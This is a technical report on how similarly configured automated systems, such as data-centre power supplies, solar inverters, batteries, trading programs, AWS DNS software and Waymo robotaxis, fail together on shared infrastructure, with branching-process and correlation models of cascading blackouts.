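A frequency of 60.092 Hz is not dangerous. The rules described in *PJM LCL Ride-through Requirements* (Egan and Choi, 2026) would require data centres to keep running normally at up to 61.2 Hz. The frequency rose so little because PJM belongs to a much larger grid that covers most of eastern North America, and all of that grid's generators shared the imbalance. The same loss would have been far more serious in Texas, which has its own smaller grid. According to *A New Threat to Power Grids* (Blunt and Hiller, 2026), the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, estimates that losing more than about 2,600 MW of demand at once would put its system at risk of failure.

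PJM described the event in more alarming terms over time. That day, it reported no impact on reliability. In November it said that such transfers "posed serious threats to the reliability and safety of the grid". By then it was asking the federal regulator to approve new requirements for data centres, so it had a reason to stress the danger. But the trend supports the later description. The two earlier losses of this kind in Virginia, in July 2024 and February 2025, were about 1,500 MW each. In March 2026 Blunt and Hiller quoted a PJM executive, Mike Bryson, wondering what would happen if 3,000 or 5,000 MW disconnected at once, and less than five months later almost 4,000 MW did. PJM already serves about 10,000 MW of large computing load and forecasts up to 30,000 MW more by 2030.

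### July 2024, when two sound schemes failed together

The 2024 event is the best explained of the three. On the evening of 10 July, a lightning arrester, a device that protects a line from voltage surges, failed on a 230 kV line and caused a permanent short circuit. Utilities set their lines to reclose automatically because most faults on overhead lines are temporary. A line struck by lightning, for example, is usually usable again once the current stops. This line reclosed at both ends together and then twice more at each end separately. NERC's *Incident Review* reports six voltage dips in 82 seconds, one from the original fault and five from the reclosings. Each dip lasted 42 to 66 milliseconds and lowered the local voltage to between 25% and 40% of normal.

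Many data centres had a scheme that counted such dips. After a set number within a set time, typically three within a minute, it moved the site to backup power and kept it there until a person reconnected it. This is a reasonable precaution, since repeated dips may be the start of a longer outage and each one draws on the batteries.

The six dips came at roughly 0, 0.5, 16, 21, 76 and 82 seconds. At the third, about 1,260 MW of data centre load disconnected from the grid and stayed off for hours. The total loss was about 1,500 MW.

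Both schemes worked as designed. Reclosing is meant to restore a line after a passing fault, and counting dips is meant to protect data centres from a failing grid. But the utility's retries produced the pattern that the data centres had set their equipment to treat as a failing grid. A modest change on either side would probably have kept most of the load connected. If the line had waited more than a minute before its second retry, that retry would not have brought the count to three dips within a minute. If the data centres' equipment had tolerated six dips, it would not have disconnected at all. Dominion now requires new large customers to stay connected through six dips of 50 to 70 milliseconds.

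The N-1 rule would not have revealed the danger. *Data Center Event*, a NERC presentation (Bauer, 2025), shows that the lost load came from about 60 connection points at 25 to 30 substations, in individual losses of 2 to 85 MW. Even the largest of these would barely affect a large grid. Together they were comparable to a large nuclear reactor only because the loads responded in the same way. Grid operators did not anticipate that response because it depended on settings inside customers' buildings.

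On 17 February 2025, about 40 data centres in the same region moved to backup power after another line fault. Smaller events have also occurred. In NERC's *Emerging Large Loads Technical Conference* (2026), a collection of presentations, Dominion reports several transfers of between 500 and 1,700 MW since July 2024. The load took more than three hours to return after the first two, but most of it returned within about 15 minutes after the others.

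### Similar settings, not identical ones

The data centres' responses varied. Dominion has put detailed power meters at 51 of them and found that some stayed connected through a fault without transferring any load, however close they were to it. One company's sites sometimes responded differently to similar voltage dips. NERC traced the 2024 loss to several kinds of equipment. Ordinary battery UPSs usually return to grid power soon after the voltage recovers, but rotary UPSs, which use a flywheel and a diesel engine, typically need a person to switch them back.

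Dominion's slides allow a rough estimate of how widely the data centres shared the response in July 2026. The 3,869 MW of lost load came from two clusters, in Loudoun and Prince William counties, and was 60% of their combined highest recorded loads of about 6,430 MW. The true share of running load was probably higher, because the two clusters do not peak at the same moment and may not have been at their peaks that morning. Some variety among the sites therefore reduced the loss, but it was still the largest transfer PJM had ever experienced. If a fleet of controllers is large enough, a similar response from half of it can exceed a grid's reserve.

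### The data centre operators' view

Shalin Savalia, an engineer who works on data centre power systems at Amazon Web Services, writes in a personal capacity in POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that the events went well from inside the building. The UPS takes over, the generators get a signal to start, and the computers carry on without losing a transaction, which Savalia calls "a clean success". An unnecessary switch to batteries costs the owner almost nothing, while a rack of servers that loses power can cost a great deal, so cautious settings made sense at each site. But as the industry grew, companies copied reference designs from campus to campus, and Savalia says these shared designs caused sites to trip together.

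PJM and Savalia disagree about what was wrong. Emanuel Bernabeu of PJM said that the data centres were too sensitive to voltage and disconnecting too early. Savalia blames a lack of coordination between two protection schemes, and argues that utilities should publish their reclosing schedules so that data centres can set their equipment to match. Wider tolerances should solve most of the problem if PJM is right, but if Savalia is right, data centres could meet a wider tolerance for single dips and still disconnect together during a series of them.

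The 2024 record supports Savalia's account of the load that stayed off the grid for hours, a loss that lasted because of how the UPSs counted the dips. Voltage fell to 25–40% of normal, too low for most computers to survive without batteries, so a brief switch to UPS power was justified. The evidence for July 2026 is less clear, since PJM says only that the transfer was "likely due to voltage ride-through performance", meaning how well the sites stay connected through brief disturbances.

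Industry guidelines did not address this problem. Talukdar, Marti and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Data Center Impact on Grid Stability*, point out that in 2024 the sites acted within the ITIC curve, a guideline on the voltage disturbances that computer equipment should tolerate. The curve is meant to protect servers, and complying with it does not ensure that the grid stays stable.

Manufacturers have started to change the equipment. In the NERC presentations, Schneider Electric says its older UPS behaviour is meant to "Protect the critical load". After a deep dip, the older UPS waits for a second of stable voltage and then, by default, takes ten seconds to return its load to the grid. With new firmware, the UPS recovers 90% of its load within 0.3 seconds of a short dip. Uniform equipment lets one manufacturer correct many sites with a software update, but a mistake in the update would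 spread just as widely.

Talukdar and colleagues tested a more adaptive replacement for the counting scheme. The replacement accounts for the depth and length of each dip and the speed of recovery, and it coordinates the UPS with a large battery. They connected the controller to a real-time simulation of a data centre and replayed the 2024 dips. The site did not lock out, and its draw from the grid returned to normal within 100 milliseconds of the voltage recovering. Verrus, which developed the design, supported the work and employed several of the authors. The test covered only one site, so it could not show how sixty sites with the same adaptive controller would behave together, which matters more for a grid.

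### Solar inverters in California and Texas

Power companies had already seen this problem with generators. On 16 August 2016, the Blue Cut fire in southern California caused several short circuits on transmission lines, and about 1,200 MW of solar generation stopped after one of them. NERC's 2017 investigation attributed about 700 MW of this loss to a measurement error. An inverter estimates frequency from the shape of the voltage wave, which the short circuit briefly distorted. Many inverters calculated a frequency below 57 Hz and tripped immediately, although the grid's actual frequency had barely changed. Most of the remaining loss came from inverters that stopped delivering current because voltage had dropped below 90% of normal.

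To correct the measurement error, the manufacturer made the inverters wait several seconds before acting on a low frequency reading, by which time the distortion would have passed. This seems to have worked. When another Californian fire caused faults in October 2017, about 900 MW of solar generation stopped, but NERC found no trips from false frequency readings. The inverters had instead responded to low voltage and to very brief voltage spikes. Correcting the shared frequency setting had left these other weaknesses in place, and nobody discovered how much they mattered until the 2017 faults.

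On 9 May 2021, a fault at a gas-fired power station near Odessa, Texas, led to the loss of about 1,100 MW of solar generation, much of it far from the fault. On 4 June 2022, a similar fault in the area led to the loss of about 1,700 MW of solar generation and more than 800 MW from conventional plants. The total of about 2,550 MW was close to 2,750 MW, the largest loss the Texas grid is designed to withstand. Many of the solar plants that failed in 2022 had also failed in 2021.

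Unlike at Blue Cut, no single setting explained most of the Odessa losses. Some inverters lost track of the timing of the grid's voltage wave. Others tripped on high voltage or excess current, and some plants disconnected because of protection elsewhere on the site. Mixing manufacturers would therefore have helped little, because different designs failed under the same conditions for different reasons. Their designers had all given priority to protecting the equipment and had not made sure that the whole plant would stay connected through an ordinary fault.

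Voluntary remedies came first here too. NERC issued alerts and guidelines, and PJM and its members approved voluntary guidelines for inverters in 2019. The repeated failures in Texas helped persuade federal regulators to order mandatory standards in 2023. Rules for data centres are following the same path more quickly. *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that both organisations sent proposals to the federal regulator in November.

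### Germany's 50.2 Hz rule

In Germany, a public rule created the hazard, and engineers found it before it caused a blackout. Connection rules from the 2000s required rooftop solar systems to switch off immediately if the grid's frequency exceeded 50.2 Hz. Removing some generation is the right response to high frequency, and the rule did no harm while solar panels were rare.

By 2011 the panels subject to the rule could produce roughly 9,000 MW on a sunny day. The grid of continental Europe held 3,000 MW of fast reserve, enough to cover the sudden loss of two very large power stations. If frequency had reached 50.2 Hz around noon, the panels would have shut off together, turning a modest surplus into a shortage up to three times the reserve. When the European grid split into three parts in November 2006, frequency in the north-eastern part had gone well above 50.2 Hz.

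German engineers replaced the single threshold with a gradual response. Newer inverters reduce their output as frequency rises from 50.2 to 51.5 Hz:

reduction in output = 0.4 × output at 50.2 Hz × (frequency − 50.2)

At 50.4 Hz, a 9,000 MW fleet would reduce its output by 0.4 × 9,000 × 0.2 = 720 MW, where the old rule would have removed all 9,000 MW. Inverters that could not reduce output gradually were to be given different cut-off frequencies, so that they would switch off in stages. A 2012 regulation required owners to modify about 300,000 existing systems, which took several years. The grid needed gradual or staggered responses, which inverters from a single manufacturer could provide without different software.

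Engineers could detect the German problem early because a published rule specified the threshold and the number of solar systems was known, so they could add up the megawatts. In Virginia, dozens of private companies held the corresponding settings, and utilities began to learn them only after 1,500 MW had disconnected.

### How far the analogy with AI controllers goes

These incidents are direct evidence that separately owned devices with similar settings, totaling thousands of megawatts, can disconnect from a grid at the same time. They are stronger evidence than a single blackout would be, because the pattern recurred on different grids and investigators could often identify the setting responsible. In Virginia and Texas, it happened again within a year or two, after the operators knew about it.

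None of the devices in these incidents was an AI controller. Each compared a measurement with a fixed limit or counted events, and devices with the same limit acted at nearly the same point. These incidents don't show whether learned policies would respond more gradually or vary more from site to site.

The owners in Virginia reached similar settings partly by copying, but also because disconnecting from the grid cost each of them far less than losing power. A company that trained a controller to avoid interruptions at its own site would give it the same incentive. Several companies could therefore train their controllers separately and still end up with policies that disconnect early, unless the training also penalised the effect on the grid.

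The solution that worked for fixed thresholds may be harder to apply to learned ones. Once a utility knows that a device disconnects after three voltage dips in a minute, it can change its reclosing schedule or ask the owner to change the count. If the limit were hidden in a learned policy, tests would have to reveal it before the utility could do either, and the utility would still have to estimate how many other sites shared it.

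## Automated systems that responded to the same signal at once

A protection relay can do little except disconnect equipment. Other automated systems have more choices, such as when to draw power, how fast to sell shares or whether to cross a junction. They can still act together if they all receive the same signal, such as a clock time, a published price or the failure of traffic lights across a district.

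### Thermostats and car chargers

Ordinary thermostats spread out electricity demand without coordination. Suppose 10,000 air conditioners each run a third of the time and draw 3 kW while running. Because they switch on and off at different times, together they draw about 10 MW. During a shortage, a utility may signal all the thermostats to let homes warm up for an hour. When the hour ends, every home is too warm, so all 10,000 air conditioners may start at once and draw 30 MW, a rebound that utilities call "snapback".

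A shared schedule can also make many devices draw power at once every morning. Zachary Lee and K. Max Zhang of Cornell University studied smart thermostats in New York State in *Unintended consequences of smart thermostats in the transition to electrified heating* (2022). Many thermostats let homes cool overnight and then warmed them at about the same time, often because owners had kept the default schedule. Lee and Zhang estimated that with electric heating this would raise the daily peak in heating demand by nearly 50%. The figure is a projection, because most homes in the state still burn gas or oil.

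In the EV Project, a large US trial of home car chargers in the early 2010s, charging demand in San Diego jumped at midnight, when the cheapest electricity rate began.

These peaks come at predictable times, so grid operators can forecast them and have generation ready. The cables and transformers that serve a single neighbourhood have less spare capacity. CE Delft's Dutch study *LS-netcongestie door kortetermijnmarktprikkels* (2025) examines the congestion that short-term market signals cause there. Random delays, which Britain has required in new home chargers since 2022, help when the start time is known in advance, but a price that changes every few minutes is harder to plan for.

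### Overshooting the balance of the Dutch grid

TenneT, which runs the Dutch transmission grid, makes companies financially responsible for matching their supply and demand over each 15-minute period. But a company can earn money by departing from its plan in a way that helps the grid, which TenneT's *Balancing markets* calls passive balancing. To make this possible, TenneT publishes a signal showing how much balancing power it has called on and at what price (*Balance delta*). When the signal indicates a surplus, a battery owner can charge very cheaply.

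Grid operators and energy companies agree that this worked well for years. Companies corrected much of the imbalance themselves, so TenneT had to buy less balancing power. Problems arose with batteries and solar farms, which can change their output much faster than a gas-fired power station.

Suppose the signal shows a surplus of 500 MW, and companies with a combined 1,000 MW of fast equipment all respond within a minute. None of them can see what the others are doing until the next signal. By then the surplus has become a shortage of 500 MW, and the power stations that TenneT had told to reduce output are still doing so, which deepens the shortage. When the new signal shows the shortage, the same companies reverse direction.

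Dutch grid operators described such swings to their regulator in March 2025, in Netbeheer Nederland's *Codewijzigingsvoorstel beperking regelsnelheid passief meeregelen*. On one morning, the national imbalance swung with an amplitude of 1,000 MW between 08:00 and 10:00 while four large sites switched on and off very rapidly. The operators thought weather was an unlikely cause because the sites switched at the same time. Their measure of swings within each 15-minute period averaged about 40 MW in late 2023 and about 60 MW in the summer of 2024. On the worst days, the grid swung between shortage and surplus in about 75% of these periods. The swings affected frequency across continental Europe, and operators in other countries complained.

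On 3 December 2024, TenneT began publishing the signal with a five-minute delay. By February, TenneT reported a slight improvement, but the swings were still larger than it could comfortably manage. Delay usually makes a feedback loop less stable if everyone keeps responding at full strength, but it probably helped here because companies had less reason to act on old information.

Two trade associations, Energie-Nederland and Energy Storage NL, wanted TenneT to publish the signal sooner, so that companies could see one another's responses and hold back. TenneT accepted that real-time data might prevent the overshoot, but feared that some companies would use the data to push the grid further out of balance for profit. Energiforsk's *Study on publication of price information for balancing markets* (2026), which compares several countries, also favours timely data to support passive balancing.

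The grid operators instead proposed that equipment responding to the signal be allowed to change its output by at most 20% of its capacity per minute, about the minimum speed TenneT requires of its slowest reserves. The associations replied that the limit would become inadequate as capacity grew. Under it, 5,000 MW of batteries could still shift by 1,000 MW in one minute. In a separate case, the regulator dropped speed limits for storage sites of 1 to 50 MW after Energie-Nederland objected.

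The associations also argued that nobody had established which companies were causing the swings. A site may change its output because of the signal or because its owner is correcting a forecast, and TenneT's meters record only the change. This makes a speed limit harder to enforce. It also weakens the evidence, because TenneT measured the collective effect well but had to infer the policies behind it.

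The experience of Zonneplan, a Dutch company that controls customers' home batteries, partly supports Declan Kelly's argument that competition discourages herding. Van Rooij (2025), in *aFRR Bidding Strategies for Home Battery Aggregators*, found that the company's revenue from passive balancing had been falling since August 2024, mainly because charging had become more expensive, but also because a growing number of periods had swings in both directions. In van Rooij's simulations, Zonneplan would have earned more throughout the period from January 2024 to March 2025 by selling reserve directly to TenneT and following its instructions. Yet the swings were still a problem in early 2025, months after the revenue began to fall.

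### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of US shares fell by about 600 points in five minutes and regained most of that loss within the next twenty. In a joint report that autumn, two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), traced the crash to an automated sale of 75,000 "E-Mini" contracts worth $4.1 billion. E-Minis are futures whose price follows the S&P 500 share index.

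The seller's program set its pace by how much other people were trading:

contracts to sell in the next minute = 0.09 × contracts traded in the last minute

The program took no account of price or time. If trading rose from 50,000 to 100,000 contracts a minute, it would sell 9,000 a minute instead of 4,500. This makes sense when heavy trading means there are many willing buyers.

On 6 May much of the heavy trading came from high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and avoid holding large positions. These programs bought some of the contracts, then began selling them, largely to one another. In one 14-second stretch they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The seller's program measured only volume, so this trading made it sell faster. It finished in about 20 minutes, whereas an earlier sale of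 similar size had taken more than five hours.

Very few traders accounted for this part of the crash. *The Flash Crash*, by Andrei Kirilenko, Albert Kyle and colleagues, identifies 16 high-frequency traders among the 15,422 accounts that traded the contract that day. Volume was more than twice the average of the previous three days. Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that the high-frequency traders did not start the crash, and that they traded much as they had before while prices fell. Trading this way made prices more volatile once the market was under unusual pressure.

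An automatic safeguard paused trading in the contract for five seconds, and prices began to recover when trading resumed. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, argued that other markets should adopt similar pauses. It had an interest in crediting its own safeguard, but the timing supports its view. Even so, many individual shares kept falling. Trading firms had set their systems to stop trading when prices moved too suddenly. This was prudent for each firm, but it left hardly any buyers, and some shares briefly sold for a cent.

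The regulators' explanation drew immediate objections. The seller said it had been one of perhaps 250 firms trading the contract at the time and had not meant to disrupt the market (Rooney, 2010, *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'*). Varma, a finance professor, complained that the regulators' report had many impressive graphs but few convincing explanations (2010, *Flash crash report is superficial and disappointing*).

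In 2015 US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader working from a house in west London, with contributing to the crash. Sarao used a program to place large sell orders and withdraw them before anyone could accept, making it look as though many people wanted to sell. He pleaded guilty in 2016 to fraud and to this practice, known as spoofing. But the program had stopped about five minutes before the market reached its lowest point. Eric Aldrich, Joseph Grundfest and Gregory Laughlin reconstructed the trading in a 2017 paper and judged it highly unlikely that Sarao's orders caused the crash. They found the regulators' original account consistent with the data.

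The regulators could see which account had placed each order, which is far more than TenneT knows about the companies that respond to its signal, but the argument over who caused the crash still lasted for years. The evidence about how the automated programs amplified the fall is better than the evidence about what started it.

### Two copies of one program at Amazon Web Services

In the October 2025 outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to other companies, copies of a program interfered with each other. A computer usually looks up another computer's address in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory, before contacting it. DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on, runs on so many machines that software has to update its DNS records constantly.

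AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes two programs, the Planner and the Enactor. The Planner kept writing new lists of addresses. Three copies of the Enactor ran independently in different groups of data centres, and each tried to apply the latest list. If one copy failed, the others could carry on.

On the night of 19 October, one Enactor ran unusually slowly. It checked that its list was newer than the one in use only once, at the start. While it ran, the Planner wrote many newer lists, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them. The slow Enactor then overwrote that list with its own old one. At the same moment, the second Enactor was deleting all lists much older than the one it had just applied, and it deleted the old list that was now in use. At 23:48 Pacific time, every address for DynamoDB's main entry point in Northern Virginia disappeared. The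 records were also left inconsistent, so no Enactor could repair them.

Each of these steps was reasonable for an Enactor working alone. Testing one Enactor would not have revealed the danger, because it arose only when two Enactors reached particular steps at nearly the same time. Running three Enactors protected AWS against the failure of one machine but also made this interaction possible.

Engineers restored the addresses by 02:25, but other automated systems had trouble recovering. One of them manages the physical servers that run customers' programs, and it must renew contact with each server every few minutes. Many of these contacts lapsed during the outage. When DynamoDB returned, the system tried to re-establish them all, but there were so many that attempts expired before finishing and went back into the queue. Engineers broke the loop by limiting new work and restarting some of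 the machines.

Later, another system began putting new servers into use before their network settings had arrived. The servers alternately failed and passed automatic health checks. The checks took working equipment out of service until engineers switched off part of the automation at 09:36. AWS says the event ended at 14:20, about fourteen and a half hours after it began, and the missing addresses account for less than three of those hours.

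AWS disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide while it fixed the flaw. Outsiders can confirm the outage but not its internal cause. ThousandEyes' *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025), which uses independent measurements of the internet, reports that the outage lasted over 15 hours and affected services including Slack and Snapchat.

### Waymo's cars in a power cut

Waymo's driverless taxis are the closest example of many AI controllers acting on shared infrastructure. They rely heavily on machine learning to drive, run the same software, and share the same streets. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire in San Francisco cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, according to Fortune (2025). Traffic lights went dark across a large part of the city, where Waymo had about 1,000 cars, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

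Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. They crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Sometimes a car sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it can go, and waits for an answer. Waymo had introduced these requests as a precaution when its service was new and its fleet smaller.

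The precaution works only if there are enough people to answer:

workers needed = requests per minute × minutes per request

Suppose 500 cars each send a request every ten minutes, and each request takes a worker half a minute to answer. The 50 requests a minute would keep 25 workers continuously busy. With only 20 workers, the queue would grow by ten requests every minute. The waiting cars would also obstruct traffic, which could lead other cars to ask for help.

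In the timeline of the event that Waymo (2026) gave California's Public Utilities Commission, the cars had no notable trouble with unlit traffic lights for the first few hours after noon. At about 17:00, requests rose far above normal, answers slowed, and some cars stood still at junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 17:55 and sent cars to park or return to their depots.

Waymo had 829 cars operating in the affected area at some point between noon and 23:00. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that counted under the commission's rules as needing outside help. After more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, so people had to retrieve a car after at most 63 of them. Waymo knew of two cars that first responders had moved by hand.

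At a hearing in March 2026, Supervisor Bilal Mahmood pointed to video of fire trucks and buses stuck behind Waymo cars, according to *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026). The surge in requests also delayed answers on the hotline that emergency crews use to reach Waymo, according to a summary of the hearing by SFCTA, the county's transportation authority.

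Stanford CIS, which studies internet law and policy, pointed out that some of the cars were blocking each other. Staff might then have to move particular cars first, which is difficult if they handle each car's request separately.

Waymo says the 1,593 stops include some that had nothing to do with dark lights, such as those caused by congestion or other drivers. It gave no figure for a normal Saturday, so nobody outside the company can work out how many extra stops the power cut caused. In early January it refused to give any numbers, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). It released them three weeks later, but reserved the right to keep confidential the regular stoppage data that would provide the missing baseline.

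The cars ran the same software but did not all stop at the same moment. Even if every long stop happened at a dark traffic light, the cars crossed more than four dark lights for each long stop. Each car met different traffic and reached its junctions at different times. But they all depended on the same remote workers, whose backlog delayed cars across the area. A power grid might have a similar weakness if thousands of AI controllers referred unusual cases to one control room. Each referral would be cautious, but a storm could produce far more than the operators could answer.

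It is also unclear how much machine learning contributed. People at Waymo decided that a car should wait for confirmation, much as data centre engineers decided how many voltage dips to tolerate. Neither of Waymo's accounts explains why cars requested help at some dark traffic lights and not at others. If a learned part of the software determined when to request help, then a learned policy and a human rule failed together.

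Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights. It can also mark a district as having a power cut so that cars there ask for help less often. This should shorten the queue, but it gives every car in the district a new shared input. If Waymo marks the wrong area, or marks it late, the cars there will all rely on the same wrong information.

### Missing comparisons

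TenneT's measurements are the strongest evidence here of how often automated systems disturb one another, because they cover ordinary days as well as bad ones. The delay TenneT introduced in December 2024 was close to an experiment, since it changed one signal for every company at a known time. But the season, prices and the number of batteries were also changing, and there was no comparable grid where the signal stayed the same.

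Like the blackout inquiries, the other cases lack a public record of uneventful days for comparison. AWS, for example, has not published how often its Enactors came close to the same collision. These events show only that such failures can happen at full scale.

It is also unclear whether more varied software would have helped. If five companies had each run 200 taxis in San Francisco with separate remote workers, a backlog at one company would not have delayed the other four. But the same traffic light outage might still have overwhelmed the remote workers at all five, since each company would have had a reason to hire only enough people for a normal day.

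## Mathematical models of spreading and simultaneous failure

With a mathematical model, an analyst can keep the size and reliability of a fleet fixed, change how much its controllers have in common, and calculate the effect. Real incidents rarely allow this comparison because they usually differ in more than one way. The arithmetic is dependable, but the accuracy of the results depends on the input numbers, and few of those exist for AI controllers.

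### Failures that cause further failures

In a branching process, each failure causes a random number of further failures, λ on average, and each of those does the same. If λ is below 1, one initial failure leads on average to

total failures = 1 + λ + λ² + λ³ + … = 1 / (1 − λ)

This gives 2 failures at λ = 0.5, 5 at λ = 0.8 and 20 at λ = 0.95. At λ = 1 or more, the sum grows without limit, and a cascade can continue until no equipment is left to fail. The simplest version of the model assumes that λ stays constant and that each failure acts independently of the others.

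Cascade sizes vary widely around the average. Analysts usually assume that the number of further failures each failure causes follows a Poisson distribution, the standard choice for counts of independent events. The total number of failures in a cascade then has a standard deviation of √(λ / (1 − λ)³). At λ = 0.95 this is 87, more than four times the average of 20. The first failure causes no others in 39% of cases, but a few cascades reach hundreds of failures.

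*Number and propagation of line outages in cascading events* (Dobson and Carreras, 2010) estimates λ from 8,864 automatic line outages recorded over ten years at a North American utility. It groups the outages by time alone. A gap of more than an hour starts a new cascade, and one of more than a minute starts a new stage within a cascade. The 6,254 outages in the initial stages were followed by 1,143 in the next, so λ, the average number of next-stage outages per outage, was 1,143 / 6,254 = 0.18. It rose to 0.38, 0.52 and 0.68 over the following three stages, then levelled off at around 0.75.

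Averaged over all stages, λ was only 0.29 because most cascades stopped almost at once. This average underestimates how much long cascades spread. If λ had stayed constant at that value, there would have been about 13 outages in the fifth stage after the initial one, but the records contain 95. When Dobson and Carreras let λ rise from stage to stage, their model closely matched the recorded distribution of cascade sizes, although they had estimated λ from the same records.

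The rise may mean that each failure leaves the grid weaker and the next failure more likely. It may also reflect the weather, since a disproportionate share of the cascades that reach the later stages happen in storms. *Exploring Cascading Outages and Weather via Processing Historic Data* (Dobson, Carrington and colleagues, 2017) covers 14 years of outages and reports a λ of 0.55 for cascades that involved weather and 0.13 for the rest. The method exaggerates this difference somewhat, because it classes a cascade as weather-related if any of its outages had a weather code, and a long cascade has more chances to include one. But *Finding a Zipf distribution and cascading propagation metric* (Dobson, 2018) uses separate storm records and still reports a large difference. A cascade had a 0.5% chance of reaching ten or more stages overall and 3.7% in a storm.

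A storm can knock down several power lines within an hour without one failure causing another, but a method that relies on timing counts these failures as propagation. The same error would occur if a faulty update disabled AI controllers one after another over ten minutes. An estimate of λ from outage records therefore measures how much failures cluster in time, and only part of that clustering comes from one failure causing another.

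### How often very large blackouts happen

Carreras, Newman and Dobson (2016), in *North American blackout time series statistics and implications for blackout risk*, analysed 22 years of blackouts reported to NERC. Over a wide range of sizes, they found

probability that a blackout exceeds x MW ∝ x^(−α)

with α close to 1. A blackout ten times as large is then about a tenth as frequent. Statisticians call this a heavy tail, because under many familiar distributions, such as the exponential, the largest blackouts would be so rare that they would never happen in practice. For the western North American grid, the data imply 243 blackouts above 1,000 MW in 200 years, and 18 above 10,000 MW, or one every 11 years.

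Because large blackouts also tend to last longer, Carreras and colleagues assumed that cost rises with the 1.5th power of the MW lost. On that assumption, blackouts above 1,000 MW carried almost 12 times the risk (probability multiplied by cost) of those between 100 and 1,000 MW. If cost is instead proportional to the MW lost, the ratio is less than 3.

A heavy tail also makes it hard to estimate average blackout size from short records. Carreras and colleagues estimated that a one-year average would fall within 500 MW of the true average only 15% of the time, and a ten-year average only slightly more than half the time. A few years without large blackouts after operators install AI controllers on a grid would therefore provide very little evidence about the controllers' effect on such blackouts.

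### Preventing small blackouts and causing large ones

Researchers disagree about what produces the heavy tail, and the answer affects what to expect from better control. One explanation is that grids drift towards a critical point, where a disturbance of any size is possible. Dobson, Carreras and colleagues describe the North American data as consistent with a grid designed and operated near such a point in *Complex Systems Analysis of Series of Blackouts*. Growing demand uses up spare capacity until blackouts occur, and the blackouts prompt companies to add capacity.

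In *Exploring Complex Systems Aspects of Blackout Risk and Mitigation*, Newman, Carreras and colleagues simulated how efforts to prevent blackouts affect a grid that engineers keep upgrading. Some measures that prevented small blackouts made large ones more likely, sometimes after a delay. A plausible reason is that small blackouts reveal weak lines and prompt repairs. If operators prevent these blackouts, the grid can go on carrying more load without those repairs, so a failure they don't stop can spread further.

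Weron and Simonsen (2005) doubt the underlying theory. In *Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions*, they concluded that the times between North American blackouts did not fit a self-organising model. Carreras and colleagues replied that these times depend on what triggers blackouts, which is separate from how a grid responds to a trigger.

Nesti, Sloothaak and Zwart (2020), in *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids*, proposed a simpler cause for the heavy tail in blackout sizes. City sizes also have a heavy tail, and when failing lines cut a region off from the rest of the grid, the largest city in it accounts for most of the shortage. In their simulations of the German grid, 98% of blackouts involved a single such separation when lines were moderately loaded, and 90% when lines were heavily loaded. This looks quite unlike a branching process, in which damage builds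 up in many small steps. However, their German model was too small to reproduce the heavy tail.

Janicka, Sloothaak and colleagues (2026), two of whom had also worked on the 2020 paper, extended the argument to road traffic and other networks in *Heavy tails in dynamic flow networks*. In *Revisiting and modeling power-law distributions in empirical outage data of power systems*, Hartmann, Deng and colleagues (2023) reviewed data from several countries and concluded that no one has yet fully explained the pattern's origin.

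AI control could repeat the effect that Newman and colleagues found. A controller that relieves crowded lines allows existing lines to carry more power, and a utility may then postpone building new ones. In the example at the beginning of this report, three 500 MW lines serve one city. If each carries 300 MW and one fails, demand can grow by 100 MW before the other two overload. If each carries 330 MW, the grid still satisfies the N-1 rule, but after a failure demand can grow by only 10 MW.

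The branching model gives a sense of how much this could matter. Suppose AI control halves the number of initial failures from 100 a year to 50, but the tighter margins raise λ from 0.5 to 0.8:

| | Without AI control | With AI control |
|---|---|---|
| Initial failures per year | 100 | 50 |
| λ | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Average total failures per year | 200 | 250 |
| Chance that one initial failure grows to 20 or more | 0.08% | 5% |
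| Cascades of 20 or more failures | One every 12 years | Two or three a year |

In the first months, staff would see half as many initial faults and might well conclude that the grid had become safer. The values of λ are invented, and nobody has measured how AI control affects it. If Nesti and colleagues are right, heavier loading would make large blackouts only modestly more frequent. If a utility instead keeps the capacity it gains as a margin, λ should fall.

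### Sites that trip together

A branching process models the failures that follow an initial failure. Controllers that share a policy can also make the initial failure much larger. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 sites of 3 MW, and each has a 0.02 probability of tripping in a given disturbance. The average loss is 1,000 × 0.02 × 3 = 60 MW whether or not the sites share a policy, but sharing one changes how much the loss varies around that average.

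Count each site as 1 if it trips and 0 if it does not. With probability p of tripping, the variance of one site's count is p(1 − p). If two sites have correlation ρ, their covariance is ρp(1 − p). The variance of the fleet's total is the sum of N variances and N(N − 1) covariances, since each of the N sites pairs with N − 1 others. Multiplying by the square of the site size c converts the count to megawatts:

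variance of loss = c² × [N p(1 − p) + N(N − 1) ρ p(1 − p)]
= c² N p(1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

For independent sites, the variance is 9 × 1,000 × 0.0196 = 176, so the standard deviation is 13 MW. A correlation of 0.1 between sites multiplies the variance by 1 + 999 × 0.1, or about 101.

| Correlation between any two sites | Average loss | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 MW | 13 MW |
| 0.01 | 60 MW | 44 MW |
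| 0.1 | 60 MW | 133 MW |
| 1 (identical behaviour) | 60 MW | 420 MW |

Identical sites lose nothing 98% of the time and all 3,000 MW the other 2%. With independent sites, even a loss of 150 MW would be almost seven standard deviations above the average.

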